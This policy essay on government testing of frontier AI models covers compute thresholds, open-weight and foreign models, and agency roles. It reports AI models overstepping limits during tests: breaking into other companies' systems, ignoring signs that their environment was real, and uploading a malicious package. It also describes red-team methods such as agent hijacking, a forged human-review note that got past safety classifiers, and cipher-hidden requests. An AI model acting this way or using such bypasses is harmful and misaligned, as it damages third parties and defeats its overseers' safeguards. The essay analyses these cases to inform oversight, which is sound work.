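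A compute threshold also gives testers early notice. California's definition covers a developer that has begun training a model and intends to use more than 10^26 operations, so under a scheme with the same wording, testers would learn about a model before it could do anything dangerous. They could use those months to write new questions and set up secure computers. The notice would be especially useful for dangers that no one has thought to test for, because a compute threshold covers large models whatever they turn out to be good at.

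Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that regulators can use training compute as a first filter for picking out models that deserve a closer look, as long as they update the threshold and combine it with other measures. Ever larger training runs have produced more capable models, and many of the new abilities can do harm as well as good. Regulators would use the threshold only to choose which models to test, and would rely on the tests to judge whether a model is dangerous.

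California has written a similar preference into law. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, its Department of Technology must recommend updates to the three definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance that they are covered, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. A secret capability score would do badly on all three criteria.

No one can fine a developer for not joining a voluntary scheme, but if outsiders know which developers are above a public threshold, they can at least see which of those have not joined.

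### Frontier models below 10^26

The case for a compute threshold assumes that the most capable models took the most computing to train. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by Anthropic co-founder and chief science officer Jared Kaplan, reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. This is strong evidence against relying on that assumption. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post by backslashN, quotes the article as adding that many used "considerably less", and cites a clarification by Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

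Kaplan was writing about how AI companies might agree to slow down, but his disclosure matters just as much for coverage. If a voluntary scheme copied California's definition of a frontier model, most of Anthropic's 2026 models would fall outside it. Vladimir Nesov, replying to the LessWrong post, guessed that the company's largest models did pass the threshold of 10^26 operations. If he is right, the scheme would cover those models but miss others that had also advanced the frontier with less training compute.

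Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute have typically been too high, which weakens the claim that outsiders can verify which developers are above a compute threshold. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that, by outside analysts' estimates, only a few models exceeded California's threshold, and even that may have been an overcount. Unlike a journalist or a rival company, an auditor with access to a developer's records could still check the figure.

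Kaplan's other data show that pretraining can be a poor guide to capability. He used pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower (better) loss than any of them but scored only 137. Loss is not the same as compute, but a rule that counted only pretraining compute would probably be inaccurate in similar ways. It would also give developers a reason to pretrain smaller models and rely more on reinforcement learning.

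The European threshold of 10^25 operations would probably catch more of these models, since a model trained with a third of 10^26 operations is still more than three times that threshold. The drawback is that it would also cover many other models. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that between 103 and 306 models will have passed 10^25 by the end of 2028. CAISI had completed a little over 40 evaluations by May 2026. The real number of models may be lower if the forecast relies on the kind of public estimates that Kaplan says were too high, but testing them would still be a lot of work for one centre.

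### Why a fixed line goes out of date

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts models evaluated on different tests on a single scale to compare how much computing older and newer models needed to reach the same level. It estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year.

At that rate, a developer could match the 7.2 × 10^25 model with 1.2 × 10^25 operations a year later and 2 × 10^24 two years later. The compute needed would fall below even the European threshold after about 13 months.

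The sixfold figure is an average over an uneven process and may not apply to every developer. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. A small company may therefore gain less from them than a leading developer does. This somewhat reduces the concern about small companies, but does little to reduce it for models trained with just under 10^26 operations, which are large enough to benefit.

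Meanwhile, as chips get cheaper and companies spend more, ordinary models also cross a fixed compute threshold. The law firm Orrick calls this "scope creep" in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Raising the threshold keeps the number of covered models manageable but exempts more of the efficient, capable ones, while lowering it covers those models along with many harmless ones.

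The threshold could instead move with the frontier, for example by covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the computing used in the largest run so far. Kumar and Manning expected that rule to cover a fairly steady 14 to 16 models a year. But it would stop covering a dangerous model once the leading developers had moved far enough ahead, a weakness shared by the "state-of-the-art" test reported in the federal framework. Applying the rule would also require knowing the size of the largest run, which companies rarely disclose.

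The more modest remedy is to revise the thresholds regularly. In California, the Department of Technology can recommend changes, but only the legislature can enact them. The parties to a voluntary scheme could agree on a new threshold in weeks.

### Covering whole developers

Kaplan's evidence is a much bigger problem for rules that judge each model by its own training run than for a rule that covers the whole developer. Once a company qualified by size, testers could ask for any of its major models, however little computing it took to train. They would not have to settle whether a particular Claude model took 9 × 10^25 or 1.1 × 10^26 operations.

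A single training run is also a small part of what a leading developer spends on computing. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour (both rough assumptions), 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million. Josh You of Epoch AI, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Some of that money goes to serving customers, but some pays for experiments that make later models more efficient. Total spending may therefore be a better guide than the size of any one run to who will be at the frontier next year.

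Company size suits audits as well, since an auditor examines the company anyway and the same controls usually apply to several models.

Company size is difficult to measure. Companies already calculate their revenue, but a laboratory with billions from investors and no product could train a very dangerous model with no revenue. California's SB 53 also uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company whose revenue jumped from $100 million in 2026 to $3 billion in 2027 would not count as large until January 2028. Revenue alone would also bring in banks and retailers that train modest models for their own use. SB 53 avoids this by requiring a large developer to pass a compute threshold too, but that again leaves out developers whose efficient models fall below the threshold.

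A threshold based on spending would cover a laboratory that has no customers, but spending is harder to check because a company such as Google buys chips for its search engine and cloud business as well as for training AI. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative, lists several measures, including a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI development and more than 500 employees working on AI. It also has a separate requirement about what the company's systems can do. Using a list like this leaves fewer gaps but loses some of the simplicity that makes company size an attractive test.

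California's government may drop size limits for some purposes. A state report in November 2026 recommended baseline standards for all AI companies, according to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). Every company could perhaps follow a short list of basic precautions, but no testing centre could examine all their models.

### Small firms that build on strong models

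Any rule based on size will miss a small firm that builds on someone else's model. For example, a ten-person company could take a powerful open-weight model and fine-tune it, or train it a little further, on examples of successful attacks. The company might spend only a few thousand dollars on computing and have no revenue. SB 53 appears to exclude such a company even if the original model was trained with more than 10^26 operations, because a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, that much computing.

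Another way is distillation, in which a firm trains a new, usually smaller model on the answers of a stronger one. Training a model with 30 billion active parameters on 5 trillion tokens this way would take about 9 × 10^23 operations, less than a tenth of the European threshold. SB 53 does not mention the computing used to train the stronger model. California's lawmakers acknowledged in their findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and might need further legislation.

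Fine-tuning is easier to deal with than distillation if the original developer is in the scheme. Testers can examine the original model with its safeguards removed, and can fine-tune it themselves to see what a small firm could make it do. A distilled model is a new model with its own strengths and weaknesses, and the developer of the stronger model it was trained to imitate may not know that it exists.

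A scheme could close the gap by counting the original model's compute towards every model derived from it, but that would cover thousands of hobbyists who adapt downloadable models for harmless purposes. A more practical scheme would use compute and company size to draw up the main list, and admit any other developer whose model does well on a published test of dangerous skills. Those other developers would still have to run the test and come forward.

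## Covering internal, open-weight and foreign models, and products

A testing scheme also has to specify when testers see a model and in what form. The federal framework focuses mainly on closed flagship models that American companies are about to release. A wider scheme would also cover models that companies are still training or using in-house, models that anyone can download, models from foreign developers that sign no agreement, and products that other firms build on any of these models.

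### Break-ins during testing

In the summer of 2026, four American developers disclosed that their models had attacked or entered other organisations' systems during tests.

OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download, in an incident that came to light in July. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Hugging Face fended off the attack, but only with considerable effort and help from open-weight models. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) instead counts OpenAI among the developers whose agents hacked into outside systems, so accounts differ on how far the models got.

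Anthropic disclosed four cases between 30 July and 9 September. According to its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In one case Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public repository from which programmers download code. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide what they had done.

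Meta reported in early August that one of its models had entered another company's systems during a test, and Google confirmed in September that Gemini had entered three companies' systems. CNN and The Indian Express covered those disclosures.

A check before release would not have stopped these break-ins, because they happened during testing. It might still have protected customers, since an evaluator who saw a model ignore signs that its surroundings were real could have urged the developer to fix that behavior before selling the model. But testing the model would not have revealed the other problem in the Anthropic cases, a stray internet connection in the test setup. To find that kind of fault, someone has to audit the company's test isolation before testing begins.

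Outside testing carries the same danger. The 19 unauthorised actions that Britain's AI Security Institute recorded in July took place in a government evaluation. A scheme that sends unfinished models to more testers adds places from which a model can reach real targets, so the testers' precautions need checking too.

The White House accord addresses the period before release more directly than Executive Order 14409 does. Mascellino reports that, under the accord, companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether a model pursues the aims its developer intended) during training as well as deployment. They should also keep their models from entering technical systems "in unintended ways", and an outside auditor or evaluator should assess whether the controls work. NIST now lists a CAISSI document called *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super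 Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. The accord and this document show that officials and companies already consider risks that arise before release.

### Models in use inside the company

Besides testing new models before release, many developers use them in-house, a practice known as internal deployment. It can begin long before a public release, and some models are never released publicly.

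Suppose a developer finishes a model in January, lets its engineers use it to write code and run experiments, gets an outside review in July, and releases it in August. By the time of the review, the model has been working with the company's code and computers for six months. During that time, a model prone to ignoring limits could have done so, a thief could have stolen it, or a dishonest employee could have misused it with few safeguards in place. If the company had kept the model for internal use only, the review would never have happened.

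The federal framework does little about this, because officials have reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. Outside evaluators then first see a model after most of its internal use is over.

The main difficulty with covering internal models is the number of versions. If five developers each produced a new internal version every two weeks, testers would face 130 versions a year, roughly three times the total number of evaluations CAISI had completed by May 2026. Testing internal models would also disrupt developers more than a release check does. The reported limit on employees' access during a federal review is tolerable for a finished product, but it could halt the work of a research team that depends on the model every day. Each outsider given access to an unfinished model also increases the risk of a leak.

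Testers do not need to see every version. A scheme could require a review only after certain events, such as when most staff first get access to a model, when it first works unsupervised with an internet connection, or when its scores on the developer's own hacking tests rise sharply. That might mean two or three reviews a year for each developer, with an auditor checking the company's monitoring in between. Unlike a public release, however, these events are visible only to the developer, so a company that skips a review may never be found out unless outsiders already have some access to its internal models.

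This extension still has the best evidence of the four, because the harm has already occurred. It also calls for inspecting test networks and monitoring rather than running more hacking benchmarks, which would add little. Such an inspection would have been directly relevant to the Anthropic cases.

### Models that anyone can download

When testers find a problem in a closed model, the developer can fix, restrict or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model can do this only until it publishes the weights, which are the model's trained parameters. After that, other people have their own copies and can change them.

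CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) includes safeguards tests of an open-weight model that Z.ai, a company in Beijing, released in June 2026. CAISI gave the model 30 requests for help with hacking, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI added publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals. It refused none of the 10 longer tasks that involved building exploits, or code that takes advantage of a software flaw. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models in the comparison.

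All of those results describe the model as Z.ai supplied it. CAISI did not test a version with the refusals removed. It notes that methods exist for removing them, and that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust, so it treats its figures as a lower bound on how easy the model is to misuse. A good safeguards score is therefore weak reassurance for an open-weight model, and the capability score matters most.

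A model's capability can also change after a test. CAISI finished testing GLM-5.2 on 8 July, and Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 five weeks later. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai achieved the new model's gains in coding and agentic work solely by fine-tuning the old one. CAISI had given GLM-5.2 about 21% on ExploitBench, which tests models on 41 flaws in the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser and gives higher scores for more powerful exploits. Z.ai reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3, according to Baptista and Chen. The size of the jump is uncertain because the two testers may have used different setups. Z.ai could also probably improve the model more than an outsider could, because it knows the model better. Even so, anyone relying on the July test would have badly underestimated what GLM-5.2's weights could become by August.

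American and European companies also release open-weight models. Amazon released Ergo, a downloadable model, on 1 December 2026. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports that Ergo passed 65% of tasks on Amazon's own coding test, against 85% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Amazon did not sign the accord, and it is not one of the five developers whose testing agreements the centre had announced by May. The federal framework, as Axios described it, covers only closed models. An American company can therefore publish the weights of a strong model without falling under any of the three arrangements. This gap may have mattered little for Ergo, which is well behind the leaders at coding, but it would also apply to a stronger successor. Mistral, a French company, released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in October, as The Next Web reported,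 and American testers can examine it only as they would a Chinese model.

Developers of open-weight models have a fair complaint about being tested, because cyber defenders benefit from their work. Hugging Face relied on open-weight models while OpenAI's models were attacking it, and Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 alongside a service that scans software for flaws. Open-weight models are also cheap. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) put the cost of running GLM-5.2 at roughly half that of leading American models, which matters to a hospital or small company that wants to check its own systems. If testing led American companies to stop publishing weights, users could still download Chinese models.

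A short test before the weights are released would avoid most of that cost, and two Chinese developers have shown that a pause is practical. Moonshot AI offered Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. British and American government testers examined the model's hacking skills in the interval, and UK AISI / CAISI (2026) reported the results on 23 July. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because of the model's skill at hacking, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai said it would use the time to test the model and strengthen its safeguards.

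The pauses seem to have done more to inform defenders than to make the models safer. The government testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting attacks, but its weights were released anyway. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that, after GLM-5.3's release, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques all failed against safeguarded Claude models. The researchers published these results through Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and sells closed models, so the comparison with Claude deserves some caution. The basic finding about GLM-5.3 fits what CAISI had seen in GLM-5.2.

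The most useful way to test an open-weight model is for the testers to remove its refusals and fine-tune it first. This takes more time and computing power than running a benchmark, so it is worth doing only for the few open-weight models near the frontier.

### Foreign models

CAISI can test Z.ai's and DeepSeek's open-weight models without an agreement, and it runs them on servers it rents. One advantage over testing a closed American model is that the developer has no part in the test and cannot see which questions the testers ask.

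CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It ran several of the same tests on GLM-5.2 that summer. The table compares both models with OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

| Test | What the model has to do | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Solve hard hacking puzzles | 32% | 39% | 71% |
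| PortBench | Rewrite programs in another language | 44% | 42% | 78% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix reported faults in real software | 74% | 75% | 81% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Solve school competition mathematics | 97% | 99% | 100% |

The Chinese models nearly match GPT-5.5 in mathematics and science, where all three are close to full marks. They score far below it on the hacking puzzles and on PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private. DeepSeek's hacking score is an estimate from part of the test.

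To turn such scores into a lag, CAISI uses an approach inspired by item response theory, which exam designers developed to compare students who answer questions of varying difficulty. Each model has a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI reports a model's capability in points, and each additional 400 points multiplies its odds of solving a task by about ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

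CAISI then estimated how far V4 Pro trailed the best American models, and found that it performed much like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro had matched American models only two months old. The difference comes largely from the choice of tests. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and some were not public, so DeepSeek could not have trained on those. This is a good argument for testing foreign models independently even when their developers publish scores.

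The eight-month figure is an average that gives each of CAISI's five areas equal weight, so school mathematics counts as much as hacking, although only hacking concerns the NSA. For GLM-5.2, CAISI also estimated hacking separately. It found the model similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and similar in hacking ability to Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. Britain's institute, AISI, also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 on its narrow hacking tasks.

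CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.3's hacking ability on 17 September and rated it the most capable open-weight model in that field, Fasano and colleagues report. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the model six to seven months behind the best closed models on an index that Epoch AI compiles. The private testing firm Irregular ran the model through 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) calls that the best result Irregular has recorded for an openly available model. In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions.

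These results conflict on how close GLM-5.3 came to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted in April because of its hacking skill. Fasano and colleagues treat the two as the same kind of threat, and Z.ai's 54.4% on ExploitBench is close to the 57% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview. A lag of six to seven months would place GLM-5.3 at the level of closed models from early 2026, before Mythos Preview existed. ExploitBench covers one skill in one piece of software, so the broader index is probably the better guide to general hacking ability, though ExploitBench might matter more to someone attacking a browser.

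Estimates of how many months Chinese models lag behind American ones are rough. American models improved suddenly in April, so a Chinese model that scores between the old level and the new one has no obvious American match. Small differences in scores also mean little, since GLM-5.2 got 21% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own report and 24% in the joint report on Kimi K3. These estimates compare only released models, so they do not show how far Chinese companies are behind the models that American developers keep in-house.

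The joint British and American test put Kimi K3 in a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. No one was defending the network, so a company with a security team would be harder to break into, but a small company with poor security might not be.

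One drawback of testing foreign models is that the government can do little about a bad result. CAISI finished assessing the GLM-5.2 model 22 days after its release, and published its assessment of GLM-5.3 about three weeks after the weights came out. By then anyone who wanted the models had them. The work also takes testers away from American models that could still be fixed. CAISI's mandate combines measuring foreign systems with promoting American ones, which gives it a reason to rate the foreign ones poorly. It reduces this risk by choosing the benchmarks in advance and by first reproducing some of the developer's own scores to show that it has set up the model correctly. The British and Epoch AI figures also point to a lag of several months.

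Tests of foreign models are still useful to people deciding whether to use a model or defend against it. A company drawn to a foreign model by its price, for example, needs to know about its safeguards. In 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* found that DeepSeek's models cost more and performed worse than American ones. By April 2026, DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI compared costs.

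Defenders can also use the estimated lag as a rough forecast. If a new American model can find flaws in common software, they should expect a downloadable model with similar skill within the year, and perhaps within four to eight months. A lead of that length weakens the complaint that a 30-day review holds back American companies while their Chinese rivals go ahead, because the review takes up a modest part of it. Defenders can use the rest to repair software. If the lead shrank to two months, the review would take up half of it, and the complaint would be much stronger.

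Closed foreign models are harder to test because testers can reach them only through the developer's own service, where the developer sees the questions and decides which safeguards apply. Before Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, the way it hosted the model limited the British and American teams to a small set of tests. An American voluntary scheme has no good way to cover a powerful Chinese model whose developer never releases the weights.

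### Products built on models

Evaluators usually test a model with a standard set of instructions and tools, but customers use it inside a product, where another firm may have added its own instructions, connected the model to private data and let it act on the customer's behalf.

The instructions and software tools added to a model change what it can do. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower in mathematics without an instruction that Z.ai recommends. CAISI's scores on SWE-Bench Verified also tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because evaluators use different instructions and software tools and let models process different amounts of text. A company that spends months building a coding agent around a model may get better results from it than the government's testers did.

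Products also create risks that a model on its own does not have. One is agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email, and the agent follows them. CAISI tests for this in a simulated office with email, a calendar and documents. None of the publicly known attacks it tried on GLM-5.2 succeeded. When an automated system kept generating new attacks, the model resisted longer than other open-weight models but not as long as closed American ones. The consequences of a hijacking depend on what the product allows the agent to do. They are much more serious if the agent can pay invoices, and so could empty a bank account, than if it can only draft replies.

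No testing centre could examine every product of this kind, since thousands of firms build on the same few models. One option is to test what the government buys. The centre's agreement with the General Services Administration does this for USAi, a platform where federal agencies can try out and use AI models. An agency can then compare models for its own work before committing to one. Unlike in a release test, a poor result has an immediate consequence, because the agency can refuse to buy. The agency can also check for problems that matter little to national security but a great deal to a benefits office, such as whether a tool invents rules or leaks personal records.

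Procurement testing covers only what companies want to sell to the government, and it may favour large suppliers that can afford to prepare for it. But its requirements could also benefit other customers, since a company that hardens an agent against hijacking for a federal customer has little reason to sell everyone else a weaker version.

Companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support, fall outside CAISI's present work because its mandate covers capabilities that may threaten national security. A user, perhaps a child, may become dependent on one or get dangerous advice during a crisis. Such harm can build up over weeks of conversation, and a model with no hacking or chemistry abilities can cause it.

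Those who want CAISI to stay focused on weapons and hacking can argue that consumer harms belong to other regulators. The Federal Trade Commission can already act against unfair or deceptive business practices, whatever technology a company uses. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and teenagers (*FTC Launches Inquiry into AI Chatbots Acting as Companions*). State attorneys general and the courts can act too. These bodies can demand documents and impose penalties, which CAISI cannot. CAISI is also small, and would have less time for weapons and hacking if it took on every complaint about chatbots.

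The argument is persuasive about enforcement but weaker about measurement, because a consumer regulator can demand a company's test results without knowing whether the tests were any good. Methods for studying AI systems in use are also immature. NIST (2026) drew on three workshops and a review of published research to list gaps in monitoring AI after deployment, and found repeated calls for guidance on methods such as field studies and incident monitoring. CAISI could help develop those methods and leave investigations to the regulators, much as NIST's measurement work already supports other agencies.

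Agents can fall on both sides of that division. A coding agent sold to small businesses could delete a customer's files, which is a consumer protection problem, or break into a bank, which is a security risk. For such products, the centre could test the underlying model with the most powerful tools customers are likely to give it, and leave faults in a particular firm's product to that firm and its regulators.

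## The case for testing by government agencies

Rishi Sunak, who created Britain's AI Security Institute as prime minister, said in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that "companies can't be left to mark their own homework" and that testing "is the job of democratic institutions." The more practical arguments are that government agencies know things about weapons and hacking that private testers aren't allowed to know, take no fees from developers, and can warn the people a dangerous model would put at risk.

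### What a government tester has that others lack

Suppose a model gives a user a procedure for making a nerve agent. To judge whether the procedure would work, a tester has to know which steps the published accounts omit or get wrong. Scientists in government weapons programmes know this. A private firm could hire one of them after retirement, but the scientist would still have to keep that knowledge secret.

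With nuclear weapons, the barrier is also legal. US law treats information about their design as classified from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out, so a company cannot lawfully write its own reference answers for a test. In 2025 Anthropic addressed this by working with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which is responsible for the American nuclear stockpile. The agency supplied a list of warning signs, which Anthropic used to build a filter that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. Anthropic reported 96% accuracy in preliminary tests.

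Secret knowledge also helps in testing a model's hacking ability. A test made from published software flaws may partly measure what the model has memorised. The NSA sees unpublished attacks and can use them to build tasks that are absent from models' training data. Secret knowledge is much less useful for finding out whether a model deceives its developer or ignores limits, because no agency has decades of classified experience with those behaviours.

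A private evaluator that depends on developers' fees may hesitate to publish a finding that could lose it a client. A government tester's salary does not depend on the result. But under a voluntary scheme, government testers depend on developers for access, which developers can withdraw. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described reports in September that the British institute would not get the two companies' new models to test. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. Access did not end completely, since the institute reported in December on tests of a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. Even so, a government tester that needs a company's goodwill to get new models has some reason to be careful about what it says about that company's models.

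Government has the clearest advantage in issuing warnings. Any evaluator that finds a dangerous ability can tell the developer and publish a report, but agencies can also brief hospitals and power companies in confidence, change the rules for federal networks and alert allied governments. The British institute was the only government body outside the United States to get Mythos for safety testing in April 2026, and it released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. The Star reported that security experts cited the findings widely.

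Governments can also act on what they learn. CAISI has no power to hold a model back, but the Congressional Research Service says the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking skills. Supporters of government testing see this as a reason to keep the tester close to the people who make such decisions, though it may also make developers wary of the tester.

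Sunak's argument from democracy is about who should decide how much risk is acceptable, which testing cannot settle. If a model raises a novice's chance of making a pathogen from 1% to 3%, someone has to judge whether its benefits justify releasing it. The people who bear the risk did not choose the company's board or its evaluators, but they can vote out a government. Legislators can also question officials under oath and cut their funding. These checks are weak when test results are kept secret from legislators and voters.

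### What government tests have found

In April 2024, the American and British governments signed an agreement for their AI testing institutes to work together. According to the US Department of Commerce, the institutes planned to align their scientific methods and carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. By the end of the year, they had tested two models before release, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The American team tested o1 on 40 public hacking challenges. The model solved 45% of them, compared with 35% for the best older model tested, and the additional challenges it solved were mainly in cryptography.

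Those scores are now out of date, but the exercise showed that two governments could get access to an unreleased commercial model, test it and agree on a joint report. The tests found no problem that is known to have changed either release.

The 2025 work produced much better evidence, because the testers found faults that the developers then fixed. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) describes about a year of help to American developers, including the latest research and evaluations, done with the British institute. CyberScoop reported that the companies gave government researchers access to their models, training data and classifiers (separate AI filters that screen requests and answers). The researchers examined how well the systems withstood outside attackers and whether they stopped ordinary users from using them to cause harm.

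OpenAI described the most striking result in a blog post that September. CAISI had tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses the web and operates a virtual computer for its user, and found two ordinary software flaws. OpenAI's engineers at first thought that other protections made the flaws impossible to exploit, but CAISI got past those protections by combining the flaws with agent hijacking. The attack, which worked about half the time, could have let an attacker control the agent's computer and impersonate the user on websites where the user was logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

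The British team had been testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse since May 2025, in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and sent the company more than a dozen reports of vulnerabilities. At Anthropic, government testers attacked successive versions of the classifiers that guard against misuse. They got past an early version by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed the content. They also hid harmful requests in ciphers. One attack worked on so many kinds of request that Anthropic redesigned the safeguards instead of patching that one vulnerability.

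These accounts come mainly from the companies, which benefit from looking cooperative. But they include embarrassing details, and NIST confirms that the improvements resulted from the government's work. The ChatGPT Agent case is particularly persuasive because the developer's own engineers had seen the flaws and misjudged them. The testing required skill in both conventional hacking and attacking AI models but, as far as anyone has disclosed, no classified information. The case is therefore better evidence that the government's testers are good than that they need classified information.

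The joint exercise NIST lists for 2026 was the July test of the Chinese model Kimi K3, which covered hacking skill and safeguards. The testers reported at most a week after Moonshot opened its online service. They found that the safeguards had not stopped the model from attempting attacks, and Moonshot published the weights anyway, so the testers could only inform people outside the company. In 2025, by contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic gave the testers inside access over months and fixed the problems the testers found.

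It is hard to judge how typical the 2025 successes are because the public has seen detailed findings from only a small part of CAISI's 40-odd evaluations, and the reports it has published in 2026 are mostly about Chinese models. The Congressional Research Service points out that the original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests. Other evaluations may have led to equally important fixes or confirmed what the developers already knew.

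Developers seem to find the work useful. Microsoft signed agreements with both governments' testers, and its *Advancing AI evaluation* describes rigorous, continuing tests as essential to trust in AI. According to the AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, such partnerships are meant to teach governments about the risks and help companies strengthen their systems. Companies that give the government an early look at their technology get free work from expert attackers.

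Government testers can also cause harm themselves. The British institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after its agents acted against real people and organisations during the July cyber tests. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that over the following weeks, with support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, the institute restricted internet access, began monitoring evaluations as they ran, and reconsidered how it designs the tests and their environments. By 1 October it could resume most of its work. The institute made the incident and the repairs public, as one would hope a public body would. Still, for several weeks one of the world's best-funded government testers could not run the tests that matter most for dangerous hacking.

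### CAISSI, the NSA and the line between them

The US government's AI testing is concentrated in two agencies, CAISSI and the NSA. CAISSI tests models for several kinds of danger and writes guidance for other testers. Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA judges whether a model's hacking ability exceeds a secret threshold.

| | CAISSI | NSA |
|---|---|---|
| Department | Commerce, through NIST | Defense |
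| Dangers | Hacking, biology, chemistry and other demonstrable risks | Hacking |
| Tests | Leads unclassified evaluations, and can take part in classified ones | Classified benchmarks |
| How it gets a model | Testing agreements, or a download if the weights are public | Voluntary submission under the framework |
| Result | Findings for the developer and officials, some public reports | A ruling on whether the model is a covered frontier model |

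The division is less clear in practice. Both agencies test for hacking, and either may do so in classified settings. The NSA has its own Super Intelligence Security Center, which works with industry on protecting AI systems. The Congressional Research Service told lawmakers in July that the order did not make clear which organisations should do technical work such as developing the benchmarks.

Combining CAISSI's and the NSA's testing would put scarce specialists in one place and spare developers from giving two sets of officials access to the same unreleased model and answering the same questions twice. It might also make the results easier to interpret. If a model solved 70% of CAISSI's hacking tasks but only 30% of the NSA's, the NSA's secret tasks might be harder, or the model might have seen material like CAISSI's tasks in training. People with access to both sets could work out which.

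One reason to keep testing separate from the NSA is that the NSA has its own uses for models that can break into computers. A scientific agency with no intelligence mission is in a better position to tell a developer to weaken that ability, or to tell the public about it.

In 2006 NIST published a standard that included Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator the NSA had promoted. Random numbers are used to make encryption keys, so anyone who can predict them can read the messages. Documents leaked in 2013 led to reports that the NSA had deliberately built in a weakness. NIST told people to stop using the generator and later withdrew it, but the episode damaged confidence in NIST's standards among the cryptographers whose help it needed. If foreign customers came to believe that CAISI's AI evaluations served American intelligence agencies, the evaluations would lose much of their value to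 the companies too.

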